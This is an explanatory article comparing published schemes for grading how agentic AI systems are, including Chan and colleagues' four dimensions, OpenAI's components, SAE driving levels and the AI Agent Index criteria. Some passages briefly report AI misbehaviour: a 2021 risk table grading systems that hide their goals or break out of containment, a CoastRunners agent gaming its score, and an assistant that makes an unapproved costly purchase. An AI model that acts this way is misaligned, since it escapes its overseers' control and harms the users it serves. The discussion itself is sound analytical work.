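# Rival sets of dimensions for scoring how agentic an AI system is

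## What it means to score agenticness

Agenticness is the degree to which a system has the properties people associate with an agent, meaning something that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings with some independence. Computer scientists have talked about agents since the 1970s, but how agentic a given system is became a practical question more recently, with software that can browse the web, run code and carry out a long task from a single instruction. Since 2021 researchers have published several schemes for scoring agenticness. Each scheme is a short list of properties that only partly overlaps with the others, and many schemes divide each property into numbered levels.

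A plain yes or no is of limited use in describing whether a system is an agent, because definitions disagree even about a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) collected seven published definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. A thermostat qualifies because it has a thermometer and a switch. Shavit and colleagues (2023) exclude it because they require that nobody has specified the system's behaviour in advance, and an engineer specified all of a thermostat's behaviour in one rule. Masterman and colleagues (2024) exclude it because they reserve the word "agent" for entities that run on language models.

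The chatbot meets that last condition but may not meet others. Masterman and colleagues also ask for planning and action over several iterations. A chatbot hardly plans when it runs one search and summarises the results, but it probably does when it works through many pages to arrange a trip. Franklin and Graesser (1997) wanted an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", and it is unclear whether a task that a user typed in counts as the system's own. Companies that sell these products also define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", beside Anthropic's, which requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use. If a fixed program decides when the chatbot searches, the chatbot might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Anthropic's.

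Several authors have therefore stopped looking for a line between agents and non-agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, looks for systems that show "to some significant degree" a combination of four properties, instead of choosing among the definitions or adding another. The properties are underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning, and they come from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2023). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour gradations because they think regulations without them will put the same burden on very different systems, making some rules needlessly strict and others dangerously loose. Lassiter and Bent worry more about research, where two teams can both report results on "agents" after testing systems with little in common.

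Even when agenticness is scored by degree, whoever compiles an index still has to decide how much is "significant". But scoring by degree makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people can agree on everything a thermostat does and find that they differ only over which of its properties should count.

### The vocabulary

Chan and colleagues use "agency" for the property, "agent" for whatever fills the role, and "agentic" as the adjective. They allow that a system can be an agent to some extent, but they restrict their usage to algorithmic systems and offer no account of agency in humans. Bent (2025), quoted in Lassiter and Bent, defines agenticness as "the degree to which a system exhibits characteristics commonly associated with an agent". This definition doesn't specify the characteristics, so a system's score depends on which ones are chosen.

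The principal is the person or body on whose behalf a system acts. The term comes from law and economics, where a client is the principal and the attorney is the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply it to AI, and note that direction can sometimes come from another AI system instead of a human. An attorney who follows instructions exactly is fully an agent in the legal sense, but a scheme that grades independence will rank a system that needs such instructions near the bottom.

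An agenticness score should also take into account the software around a model and the setting where it is deployed. A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. Developers build a scaffold around it, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that the result of one step feeds the next. Someone then deploys this system in a particular setting, with particular permissions and a certain amount of supervision. If a model that could only read web pages is now allowed to pay for things with its user's card, its score should change even though the model is the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect large differences of this kind between systems that share an underlying model. They give the example of memory, which lets a system carry out sequences of actions that persist over time. For the same reason, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk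 Classification Framework (ARC)*, tell users of their risk-rating tool to score a system again whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment change.

In a scoring scheme, a dimension is a property that a system can have more or less of. A level is one step on a dimension. A profile lists a system's level on each dimension without adding the levels up.

### What the numbers can and cannot carry

Levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks systems by how agentic they are but doesn't measure the distance between them. A system at level 4 is more agentic than one at level 2, but that doesn't make it twice as agentic, and the step from level 1 to 2 may be far smaller than the step from 3 to 4.

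If the levels on each dimension show only order, adding them can produce an arbitrary ranking. Imagine a scheme with two dimensions, independence and breadth, each scored from 0 to 4. System P is a warehouse robot that works unattended at one job, and its profile is (4, 1). System Q is an office assistant that handles a wider range of tasks and checks in with its user, and its profile is (2, 2). P has the higher total, 5 to 4. Now relabel the five levels of breadth as 0, 1, 4, 6 and 9. The systems and the order of the levels haven't changed, but Q now has the higher total, 6 to 5, so the ranking depends on the choice of labels. To add levels, one must also assume that the steps within a dimension are equal in size and that a step on one dimension is worth a known number of steps on the other.

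Relabelling never changes whether one system *dominates* another, meaning that it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A third system R at (4, 2) dominates both P and Q. P and Q are incomparable because P is higher on independence and Q is higher on breadth. The scheme therefore can't determine which of them is more agentic, though a person who cares mainly about independence could still rank P higher.

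Adding dimensions to a scheme gives more detail but makes it less likely that one system will dominate another and so rank clearly above it. If levels on different dimensions were unrelated and ties never happened, one system would dominate in half of all comparisons with two dimensions, an eighth with four, and a sixteenth with five. Real dimensions probably rise together to some extent, which makes dominance more common than this.

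People who need a single verdict have to reduce the profile to one result. Liu and colleagues score a system from 1 to 3 on each of twelve risk dimensions and take the average, with an override so that averaging cannot hide a high score. As they state the rules, though, the average never affects the tier. Any 3 puts the system in the high-risk tier, and a highest score of 2 puts it in at least the medium tier. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, which is below the cutoff of 1.5. The highest score therefore determines the tier, except that a separate autonomy rating can also raise it. Using the highest score assumes less than adding the scores, because the steps between scores don't have to be equal, but it does treat a 3 on one dimension as being as serious as a 3 on any other.

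### Two older scales

Engineers who study automation had also moved from yes-or-no categories to degrees. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers traditionally assigned each task to either the human or the machine, and later took up intermediate levels to keep the operator involved. An operator who has no part in a process tends to lose track of it and then cope badly when it goes wrong.

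The first scale in this line is much older than that paper. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and it distinguished ten levels of automation. These range from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the machine performs the entire task without help or direction. In between, the computer first offers options, then recommends one, then acts if the human approves, and eventually acts first and reports afterwards. Sheridan and Verplank meant their three-page table to lay out design options, and did not much expect anyone to reach the top level. Later writers mostly reproduced the table as ten short lines. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

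A single ladder of this sort assumes that automation and human control trade off along one line. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens relaxed this assumption in 2000 by rating automation separately for four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can then be highly automated in the first stage and barely at all in the third, so it has a profile of four levels instead of a single level.

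The other model is for cars. SAE, an international association of engineers, first issued its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in 2014. The 2021 version has six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, Level 1 adds one automated system, and Level 2 combines several while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3, the vehicle handles all of the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. Level 4 needs no driver under specified conditions, and Level 5 never needs one.

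This single scale combines several kinds of change. From level 1 to 2, the number of automated functions grows. From 3 to 4, the human stops being the fallback. From 4 to 5, the range of conditions grows while the human's part stays the same. Combining these changes seems workable for driving, which is one task with a fairly well understood set of conditions. It is less clear that this approach carries over to software that might do anything from booking flights to writing code, where the range of conditions looks like a separate dimension.

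Two of the standard's conventions matter for anyone who borrows it. First, the level applies to the features in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. Second, the level depends on the roles the designers intended, regardless of what people actually do. In SAE's own example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. If applied to AI agents, the second convention would give the same level to a system whose user reads every proposed action and to one whose user clicks "approve" without looking. That may be fine for judging a design, but it is a serious gap when judging how much supervision a system really gets.

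Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted SAE International's levels into a scale of autonomy, although SAE lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term and uses "automation" instead.

### A scheme from 2021

Before the current schemes, Williams and Yampolskiy's *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) graded AI systems from 0 to 3 on four dimensions. On every dimension, the top level refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's. The grading is part of a guide to accident risk, which also covers the larger system around the AI, such as how quickly its outputs take effect and whether an operator can correct them.

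| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Escape potential | Anthropomorphization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or none (an if-statement) | No goal-seeking (conventional software) | None | None (a calculator) |
| 1 | Limited, well-understood optimisation (an image classifier, the language model GPT-2) | Basic goal-seeking (numerical optimisation) | May reach its goal in unexpected and unwanted ways | Surface resemblance to a human (robotic pets) |
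| 2 | Has goals and interacts repeatedly with an environment (reinforcement learners) | Seeks subgoals and may exploit flaws in its reward | Intentionally seeks to hack its environment | Adds speech or human-like movement (Alexa) |
| 3 | Acts independently on intrinsic motivation (humans, AGI) | Pursues self-improvement and can hide its goals (humans, AGI) | Able and driven to break through most containment (AGI) | Can pass for a human in unrestricted conversation (AGI) |

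The thermostat is a clear case. Williams and Yampolskiy observe that its goal is so easy to understand that people hardly regard it as a goal, only as what the device does. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, is less clear. They place it at level 0 on all four dimensions, but they also describe it as constantly sensing and mapping its surroundings, which sounds much like the repeated interaction of autonomy level 2. Their description of level 0 may explain the score, since it covers programs that someone designed explicitly and that should do nothing unexpected unless they have a bug. The autonomy dimension therefore tracks both whether a system interacts with an environment and whether its behaviour came out of an optimisation process, and the Roomba meets only the first criterion.

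The dimensions also overlap at their highest levels. The description of autonomy level 3 already includes seeking to escape confinement, which escape potential is supposed to grade. Anthropomorphization differs from the other dimensions because it concerns how people perceive a system, not what it can do. A chatbot that only answers questions could rate high on it, and neither Chan and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a counterpart to it. It makes more sense in a guide to risk, since Williams and Yampolskiy fear that friendly, human-seeming products mislead both the public and researchers about the state of the technology.

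They never add the levels up. If any of the four reaches level 2, they recommend staff training, an ethics board, and security measures that treat the AI as a weak human adversary. If any is at level 3 or may get there, they recommend physically cutting the system off from outside networks, setting strict rules for interacting with it, and bringing in outside safety experts.

### Schemes and their purposes

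An author's purpose affects which dimensions they choose. An author ranking risks has reason to consider how far a system's actions reach into the world, and one organising tests has reason to include whatever researchers already test. The table takes two schemes from other authors' work. Morris and colleagues' scheme appears as described by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and by Liu and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues' scheme appears as Liu and colleagues use it.

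| Authors | Date | Dimensions | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy | 2021 | Autonomy, goal complexity, escape potential, anthropomorphization | To assess the risks of an AI application before it fails |
| Chan and colleagues | 2023 | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | To identify what goes with increasing agency in algorithmic systems, as part of an account of their harms |
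| Morris and colleagues | 2024 | Performance and generality, with autonomy alongside | To classify AI systems by capability on the way to AGI |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 2025 | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | To help developers and policymakers fit governance to different kinds of agent |
| Feng and colleagues | 2025 | Autonomy only, in five levels named after the user's role | To describe how much freedom an agent has in relation to its user |
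| Lassiter and Bent, building on Bent | 2025–2026 | Environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence | To make evaluations of agents comparable and reproducible |

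## Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning

Alan Chan and 21 co-authors presented *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* at the 2023 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They chose the word "agency" to draw attention to how machine-learning systems respond to their surroundings and surprise their makers. They wanted to correct what they saw as a fairly common view that developers fully control how an algorithmic system behaves, and they cite a review that defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". They distinguish agency from bugs, since a system can do something nobody foresaw without any mistake in the code.

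They offer no yes-or-no definition. Instead they name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, "especially in combination".

| Dimension | The degree to which the system ... |
|---|---|
| Underspecification | "can accomplish a goal provided by operators or designers" when nobody has given it "a concrete specification of how" |
| Directness of impact | takes actions that "affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human" |
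| Goal-directedness | "acts as if it is designed/trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective" |
| Long-term planning | "is designed/trained to make decisions that are temporally dependent upon one another" in order to reach a goal, or to predict far ahead, or both |

Decisions are temporally dependent when later ones rest on earlier ones, as when a chess player gives up a pawn to prepare an attack.

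This definition of long-term planning includes predicting far ahead, so a climate model that forecasts temperatures for 2100 has some long-term planning, though it makes no decisions. The definition also refers to what the makers designed or trained a system to do, so it could exclude planning that nobody aimed for. Chan and colleagues discuss this possibility under the name "emergent agency". Their examples include language models that reason much better in sequence when the prompt contains "let's think step-by-step", although their training consisted of modelling internet text. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) later restated the four dimensions, and its wording for this one is how far a system "can achieve goals over long time-horizons", which covers planning whatever its origin.

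### The literature-review example

Chan and colleagues illustrate an increase in agency by comparing two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses which results to open, reads the papers, follows up their references, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and look through the related work on the internet by itself. WebGPT, a language model from OpenAI that browses the web to answer questions, could already do this to some extent.

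The paper doesn't assess its example on each dimension, but doing so shows which ones have changed. Underspecification increases most, because the user used to direct every step and now supplies only a topic. Long-term planning also increases, because what the system reads next depends on what it has just found. Goal-directedness is harder to judge. The system behaves as if it were trying to produce a good review, but it isn't obvious that the quality of a review is a quantifiable objective.

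Directness of impact hardly changes. Nobody intervenes while the system is reading, but it produces a document, which has little effect until a person reads it and acts on it. If the system could also use the user's card to buy the articles it couldn't open, its directness would rise while the other three dimensions stayed the same.

Chan and colleagues add that the user of the second system wouldn't need to specify which papers were relevant, "or be able to". This is convenient but gives the user less control, and loss of control was their reason for discussing agency.

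### Where the dimensions come from

Three of the four dimensions come from principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies delegation. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents. Directness of impact comes from the agent acting on the principal's behalf. Long-term planning comes from the principal's goals, which may lie far in the future. Underspecification comes from the principal not telling the agent how to do the task.

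None of Chan and colleagues' four dimensions measures how far a system's goals depart from its principal's. Economists care about delegation largely because the two sides want different things. An estate agent on commission, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a high price. Chan and colleagues mention this difference in incentives and maintain that algorithmic systems can have incentives too, but a loyal system and a disloyal one could get the same scores on their dimensions. That seems right for a measure of agency, since a disloyal employee is no more of an agent than a loyal one. High scores alone therefore don't show that a system is dangerous.

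Goal-directedness comes from AI textbooks. In Russell and Norvig's standard introduction, a rational agent chooses the action it expects to do best on a performance measure, given what it has sensed and what it knew at the start. The performance measure is close to the "quantifiable objective" in the definition above. Chan and colleagues don't require rationality, so a system that pursues its objective badly can still be goal-directed. Russell and Norvig also say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own learning, and Chan and colleagues see underspecification in this idea of autonomy.

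The other textbook is Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning, a way of training systems by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent tries to maximise its reward over time. Suppose one action gives a reward of 3 now and leads to a situation that gives another 3, while a second action gives nothing now but leads to a situation that gives 10. A system that maximises only the next reward takes the first action, and one that plans takes the second. This setup therefore includes both a quantifiable objective and decisions that depend on one another.

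Chan and colleagues don't restrict agency to systems trained in this way. They note that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, can plan. In their view, an algorithm built only to predict what users will like also becomes more agentic if it does better by shifting users' interests than by improving its predictions.

### What "underspecification" meant before

For their definition of underspecification, Chan and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which uses the word for something else, a fault in the way people train models. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test data of the same kind as the training data. Such models can still behave very differently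 in the real world. D'Amour and colleagues varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements in training. Models with equivalent test results then diverged on stress tests of how they handled particular situations. They found the problem in every application they tried: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

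A more general definition from the same paper covers both uses. The solution to a problem is underspecified if many distinct solutions solve it equally well. The single equation x + y = 10 is underspecified in this sense. So is a request for a literature review, because many selections of papers would satisfy it.

D'Amour and colleagues used "underspecification" to describe a pipeline that leaves open which model it will produce, while Chan and colleagues use it to describe a system that can accomplish a goal without detailed instructions on how to reach it. This turns a defect into an ability, so a reader who knows the older sense could easily take a high score as a sign of poor engineering.

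Both papers raise the concern that setting a system's target doesn't determine how it will behave. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to leave the track and turn in circles, collecting a high score without finishing the race. The same freedom can be useful. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that had looked confused. Chan and colleagues cite this as evidence that a system left to find its own solution may find a better one than people would.

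The new definition refers to "operators or designers", and a system's score can depend on which of the two is meant. Designers don't tell an image classifier how to recognise a tumour, so almost any system that learned its task from data rates high on underspecification relative to its designers. The dimension distinguishes between such systems only if it measures how much the *user* has to specify.

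### Autonomy and the factory robot

Chan and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy off their list. They say it corresponds most closely to directness of impact but overlaps with the other three dimensions, and so mixes things they want to keep apart. They quote the roboticist George Bekey, who defines autonomy as the ability to work without a human operator "for a protracted period of time". Russell and Norvig's definition, relying on one's own learning, is much closer to underspecification. These definitions point to different dimensions, which is a good reason to avoid the term.

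Chan and colleagues write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but "do not have agency", because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. This is surprisingly categorical, since Chan and colleagues otherwise treat agency as a matter of degree. The table checks the claim against their own definitions, using a welding robot that repeats a fixed program. For comparison, it includes a controller for data-centre cooling trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of system they list among the increasingly agentic ones that companies already use.

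| Dimension | Welding robot | Cooling controller |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: engineers programmed every movement | High: it works out for itself which settings to use |
| Directness of impact | High: nobody stands between the robot and the weld | High, if it changes settings without an operator's approval |
| Goal-directedness | Unclear: it only repeats movements, though it acts as if it aimed at accurate welds | High: its training rewards a measured quantity |
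| Long-term planning | Low: the robot makes no decisions | Fairly high: each setting affects the temperatures it has to deal with later |

Chan and colleagues' verdict is roughly right, since the robot does score low overall, but by their definitions it does so because engineers specified its movements and left it nothing to decide. The reasons they give, that it stays inside a factory and affects only the intended product, make no difference to any of the four dimensions. Confinement can't explain the low score, because the cooling controller also works within one building, and a robot that planned its own way of sorting mixed parts would score higher without leaving the factory. The example seems to rely on an unstated fifth dimension, something like how much of the world a system can reach.

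### Levels and combination

Chan and colleagues do not divide any of the four dimensions into levels. They suggest that others develop quantitative and qualitative metrics from their characterisation, and mention existing work that measures planning and goal-directedness. They also suggest that regulators could forbid systems above a certain threshold of agency from being used in sectors such as energy, finance, health care or criminal justice. Applying such a threshold would require levels for each dimension and a rule for combining the four levels into one overall rating, and the scheme provides neither.

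The paper states that a system has more agency the more of the characteristics it has, "particularly in combination". The first part of this statement ranks two systems only when one scores at least as high as the other on every characteristic and higher on at least one. The second part may mean that raising one characteristic adds more agency when the others are already high, but this has no definite meaning on a scale that shows only the order of systems, not the size of the differences between them.

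For example, if two dimensions can each be 1 or 2 and agency is their product, raising the second from 1 to 2 adds one unit of agency when the first is 1 and two units when it is 2, so the dimensions reinforce each other. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each product changes the possible totals from 1, 2, 2 and 4 to 0, 1, 1 and 2. The ranking of systems stays the same, but the same increase now adds one unit in both cases, so the dimensions no longer reinforce each other.

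On an ordinal scale, it would make sense to use a stricter rule under which a system has only as much agency as its lowest dimension allows. Some of Chan and colleagues' remarks fit this rule. The factory robot acts directly but has no agency, apparently because it lacks other things. They also discuss protocols for autonomous weapons that keep a human in the loop so that "all agency rests with human controllers". Requiring a human decision lowers only the weapon's directness of impact, yet on this description it removes all of the weapon's agency. The one-sentence definition in *Visibility into AI Agents* also fits the rule, since it combines direct action, distant goals, little human involvement and few instructions in a single condition.

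The literature review example doesn't fit the strict rule. Directness of impact is low in both versions, so under that rule the system that needs only a topic would have barely more agency than the search engine. Chan and colleagues chose the example to show that it has considerably more. Their examples therefore don't establish a single rule, and anyone who wants to rank systems with this scheme has to supply one.

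### Breadth and competence

The scheme also has no dimension for how many kinds of task a system can handle, apparently by design. A system that only trades shares could therefore be as agentic as one that runs a whole office. Chan and colleagues write that systems which work competently across many tasks are plausibly more useful "regardless of how agentic they are". They mention GATO, a single model that can play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and control a robot. They expect breadth to decide which agentic systems people use.

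Others do treat breadth as a dimension. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) collects the factors that make a system more agentic according to existing definitions, and one of them is the complexity of its environment, including the range of tasks and domains. There is some reason to include it, because a system that meets many different situations is harder to instruct in advance. But then some of the effect of breadth should already appear as underspecification, and a separate dimension would count that part twice.

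Underspecification is the only one of the four dimensions that depends on competence, because its definition includes the words "can accomplish". If two systems receive the same vague instruction, and one succeeds nine times out of ten while the other succeeds twice, the first presumably rates higher. By contrast, a program that trades without human approval has an equally direct impact whether it makes or loses money.

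### Whether "agency" hides human responsibility

Critics had objected to this kind of language before the scheme appeared. AI Myths, a website by the researcher Daniel Leufer and collaborators, criticises the headline "AI can now design cities, but should we let it?" The researchers behind the project had used machine learning to analyse a survey about which street images people found beautiful, and then to edit pictures of ugly streets to match. Readers who believe that an AI produced the designs by itself are unlikely to ask who answered the survey, yet if the respondents were mostly young, white, middle-class people, the tool might promote gentrification. A short summary of the site in Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 Harmful Myths About AI* adds that the agency myth "diffuses accountability when AI does something harmful".

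Chan and colleagues say they strongly agree with these concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They separate agency from responsibility, so calling a system agentic does not make its makers less responsible. The law already holds principals responsible in connection with their agents, as when employers are liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm. They also want people to look beyond individuals to the economic incentives and company cultures that shape what developers do. They argue that people who decide in advance that software cannot have agency will fail to notice when they are handing over their own agency.

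The legal comparison could be stronger. Negligent hiring concerns an employer's carelessness in choosing someone, so it doesn't cover a careful employer whose agent does harm anyway. AI Myths itself contains a closer parallel in vicarious liability, under which an owner can be liable for a harmful act by the system. Chan and colleagues also cite a survey about fictional AI robots, in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible. This is some evidence that people can see a machine act and still hold its makers responsible. But as they describe it, the survey didn't test the critics' worry that *calling* a product an agent changes whom people blame.

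In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle challenge the premise that a system can have more or less agency, and name Chan and colleagues among those who accept it. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, which varies with the observer and the situation, and that it makes no sense to say it "increases" in a system. They cite a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others didn't. They also think companies have a motive for promoting the idea of increasing agency, since blame can then pass from the developer to an opaque neural network.

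Separating agency from responsibility doesn't answer Timaite and Castelle's objection, because they deny that there is a property to separate. However, their argument weakens the case for a total agency score more than the case for scoring individual dimensions. Two observers who disagree about whether to call a system an agent can still agree on whether a human approved a payment before it went out, because that is a fact about how someone set the system up. But they might not agree that directness of impact and the other dimensions add up to agency.

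### Use in the first AI Agent Index

The largest early application of the scheme was *The AI Agent Index*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in February 2025. It used reworded versions of the four dimensions to decide which systems to include. The definition of goal-directedness dropped the word "quantifiable", so a system whose goal is to produce a good literature review qualifies more easily. Long-term planning became the ability to reason about a problem, construct a plan and carry it out step by step. Prediction no longer counts as planning, so the climate model does not meet this criterion.

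They compared each system with ChatGPT-4o instead of assigning levels. To be included, a system needed a "meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation, take customised instructions and summarise web searches. They excluded IBM WatsonX and Talkdesk, among others, for not meeting this standard. A single reference system is a sensible substitute for a scale, but the dimensions still have to be combined, since a candidate might exceed ChatGPT-4o on one and fall short on another.

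Casper and colleagues also reintroduced breadth as a requirement, although none of the four dimensions requires it. They excluded systems that couldn't "open-endedly accomplish a diverse range of tasks", such as tools that only propose solutions to requests in a code repository. They also used their discretion to admit systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

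The resulting list has 67 systems, each with a card of 33 fields. The fields include the underlying model, the tools, the developer's country and any safety testing. One field describes the actions a system can take and another describes how it reasons, plans and remembers, but none records a level on any of the four dimensions. Readers can tell that a system passed the test, but not by how much or on which dimension.

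The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), changed the criteria and requires a system to meet all four of the new ones, which are autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. Directness of impact is now covered mainly by environmental interaction, which in practice means that the system can choose its tools and has write access to a computer. Long-term planning is part of goal complexity, which in practice requires at least three tool calls that the system makes on its own. Underspecification is divided between goal complexity and generality, and goal-directedness is not a separate criterion. Autonomy, which Chan and colleagues had rejected as a mixture, comes first on the new list, and Staufer and colleagues cite them in support of it. The new index covers only 30 systems. IBM's watsonx is now one of them, possibly as much because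 the product changed as because the criteria did.

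## Two schemes that define agenticness itself: OpenAI 2023 and Duke 2025–2026

Chan and colleagues listed characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, without defining agency itself. A group at OpenAI in 2023 and another at Duke University in 2025 and 2026 defined agenticness directly and divided it into dimensions. The Duke scheme borrows from OpenAI's, and both grade adaptation but define it differently.

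### OpenAI's four components

In the December 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues define agenticness as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" with little direct human supervision. Each part of this definition is a component of agenticness.

| Component | What it grades | Example of a higher and a lower system |
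|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve | A system that correctly answers analytical questions about law and programming; a classifier that only sorts the same questions into "law" and "programming" |
| Environmental complexity | How complex the environments are in which it can succeed, for instance because they involve several domains, many stakeholders, long time horizons or several tools | A program that plays any board game expertly; one that plays only chess |
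| Adaptability | How well it reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances | A human customer-service representative; an automated service that follows rules |
| Independent execution | How reliably it achieves its goals with little human intervention or supervision | A car at level 3 of driving automation; a car that a human has to operate continuously |

Shavit and colleagues set no levels. Their white paper is mainly about safety practices, such as requiring a user's approval for certain actions. They think many or all of these practices would also suit other definitions of an agent, so little in their argument depends on having exactly these four components.

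Shavit and colleagues grade how complex a system's goals are. Unlike Chan and colleagues, they don't grade goal-directedness. They assume that an agentic system can be modelled as having goals, which may be only the instructions it received.

Competence also matters much more in OpenAI's scheme than in Chan and colleagues', where only underspecification depends on it. All four of OpenAI's components depend on what a system can achieve or how well it copes. In one of the white paper's examples, a user who doesn't live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. This assistant would rate high on Chan and colleagues' directness of impact, because no human stood between it and the purchase. But if it often made such mistakes, it would rate low on OpenAI's independent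 execution, because it wouldn't reliably achieve its goals.

An assistant that spends money badly without supervision can thus score lower than one that spends it well. That is reasonable if agenticness is meant to describe a useful ability, and Shavit and colleagues argue that it often makes systems more beneficial, provided they are safe. In their example, a tool that classifies radiology images would save the radiologist far more time if it also compiled reports and asked patients follow-up questions. But a score used to warn of danger could understate it, because incompetence lowers the score.

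### What OpenAI leaves out

Shavit and colleagues separate agenticness from consciousness, moral patienthood (having interests that matter morally) and self-motivation. They mostly have in mind systems that pursue goals set by humans. Williams and Yampolskiy reserved their top level of autonomy for systems with intrinsic motivation, whereas under OpenAI's definition a system could be highly agentic without choosing its own goals. Neither a human-like appearance nor a body makes a system more agentic under that definition, and Shavit and colleagues consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots.

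They also exclude generality and performance on a given task, but these are hard to separate from agenticness. Goal complexity explicitly includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and the board-game example compares a broad system with a narrow one. Shavit and colleagues say that better performance and greater generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent, which would make them causes of agenticness rather than parts of it. This distinction works for a model that gets better at reading web pages until its user can let it shop alone, but not for the chess program, because learning to play more games would itself raise the program's environmental complexity.

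### Why Bent wanted to redefine "agent"

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes two papers from the same AI conference with "agents" in their titles. In one, a hierarchy of language models makes medical decisions. In the other, programs trained by reinforcement learning play hide-and-seek and look for treasure. This inconsistent use of the term is also a problem for benchmarks, because their makers test whatever they assume an agent to be, and those assumptions may not overlap.

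Bent also worries about how these definitions reach the public and policymakers. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, requires an agent to use a language model to decide an application's control flow, which excludes hide-and-seek programs that have no language model. A nonprofit advocacy group borrowed OpenAI's definition of agenticness, renamed it "agenticity", and added "agentiality", the degree to which a system is authorised to represent its user. People working on public policy have already cited this pair. Bent fears that policies will rest on obsolete or incomplete definitions, and Raji and Bashir (2026) repeat the warning in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers.

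*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) independently supports the claim that usage is inconsistent. It reports "stark differences" between descriptions of AI agents and finds ambiguous language common in product descriptions. Bent quotes Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who warned as early as 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term". Researchers have worked without an agreed definition since then, so the harm may be tolerable, but Bent argues that the costs of ambiguity outweigh the trouble of changing the terminology. Bent's evidence consists mainly of conflicting definitions, however, and includes no case in which a conflict led to a failed study or a bad policy.

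### An entry test and five dimensions

Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4. Bent draws one, and grades only the systems that pass three requirements:

- The system's actions have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals through planning in several steps, and adapts them to its environment.
- It maintains a representation of the state of its environment and keeps it between interactions.

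A basic chatbot fails the first requirement because it only turns inputs into outputs. A language model with tools may meet all three, depending on how its developers built it.

Bent then grades five dimensions, each at a threshold, intermediate or advanced level. Bent gives an example for every level.

| Dimension | What it covers | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Perceiving, understanding and manipulating an environment | A robotic arm that picks up parts from set locations | A delivery robot that changes its path around obstacles | A household robot that cooks, choosing and combining utensils |
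| Learning and adaptation | Improving performance and adjusting to new situations over time | A document classifier that engineers retrain periodically | A quality-control system that adjusts to new product variations | A traffic system that learns continuously and applies lessons from one district in another |
| Autonomy | Operating without constant guidance, including when something goes wrong | A trading system with predetermined fallbacks | An inspection drone that diagnoses faults and picks a remedy | A factory controller that works out remedies for new faults |
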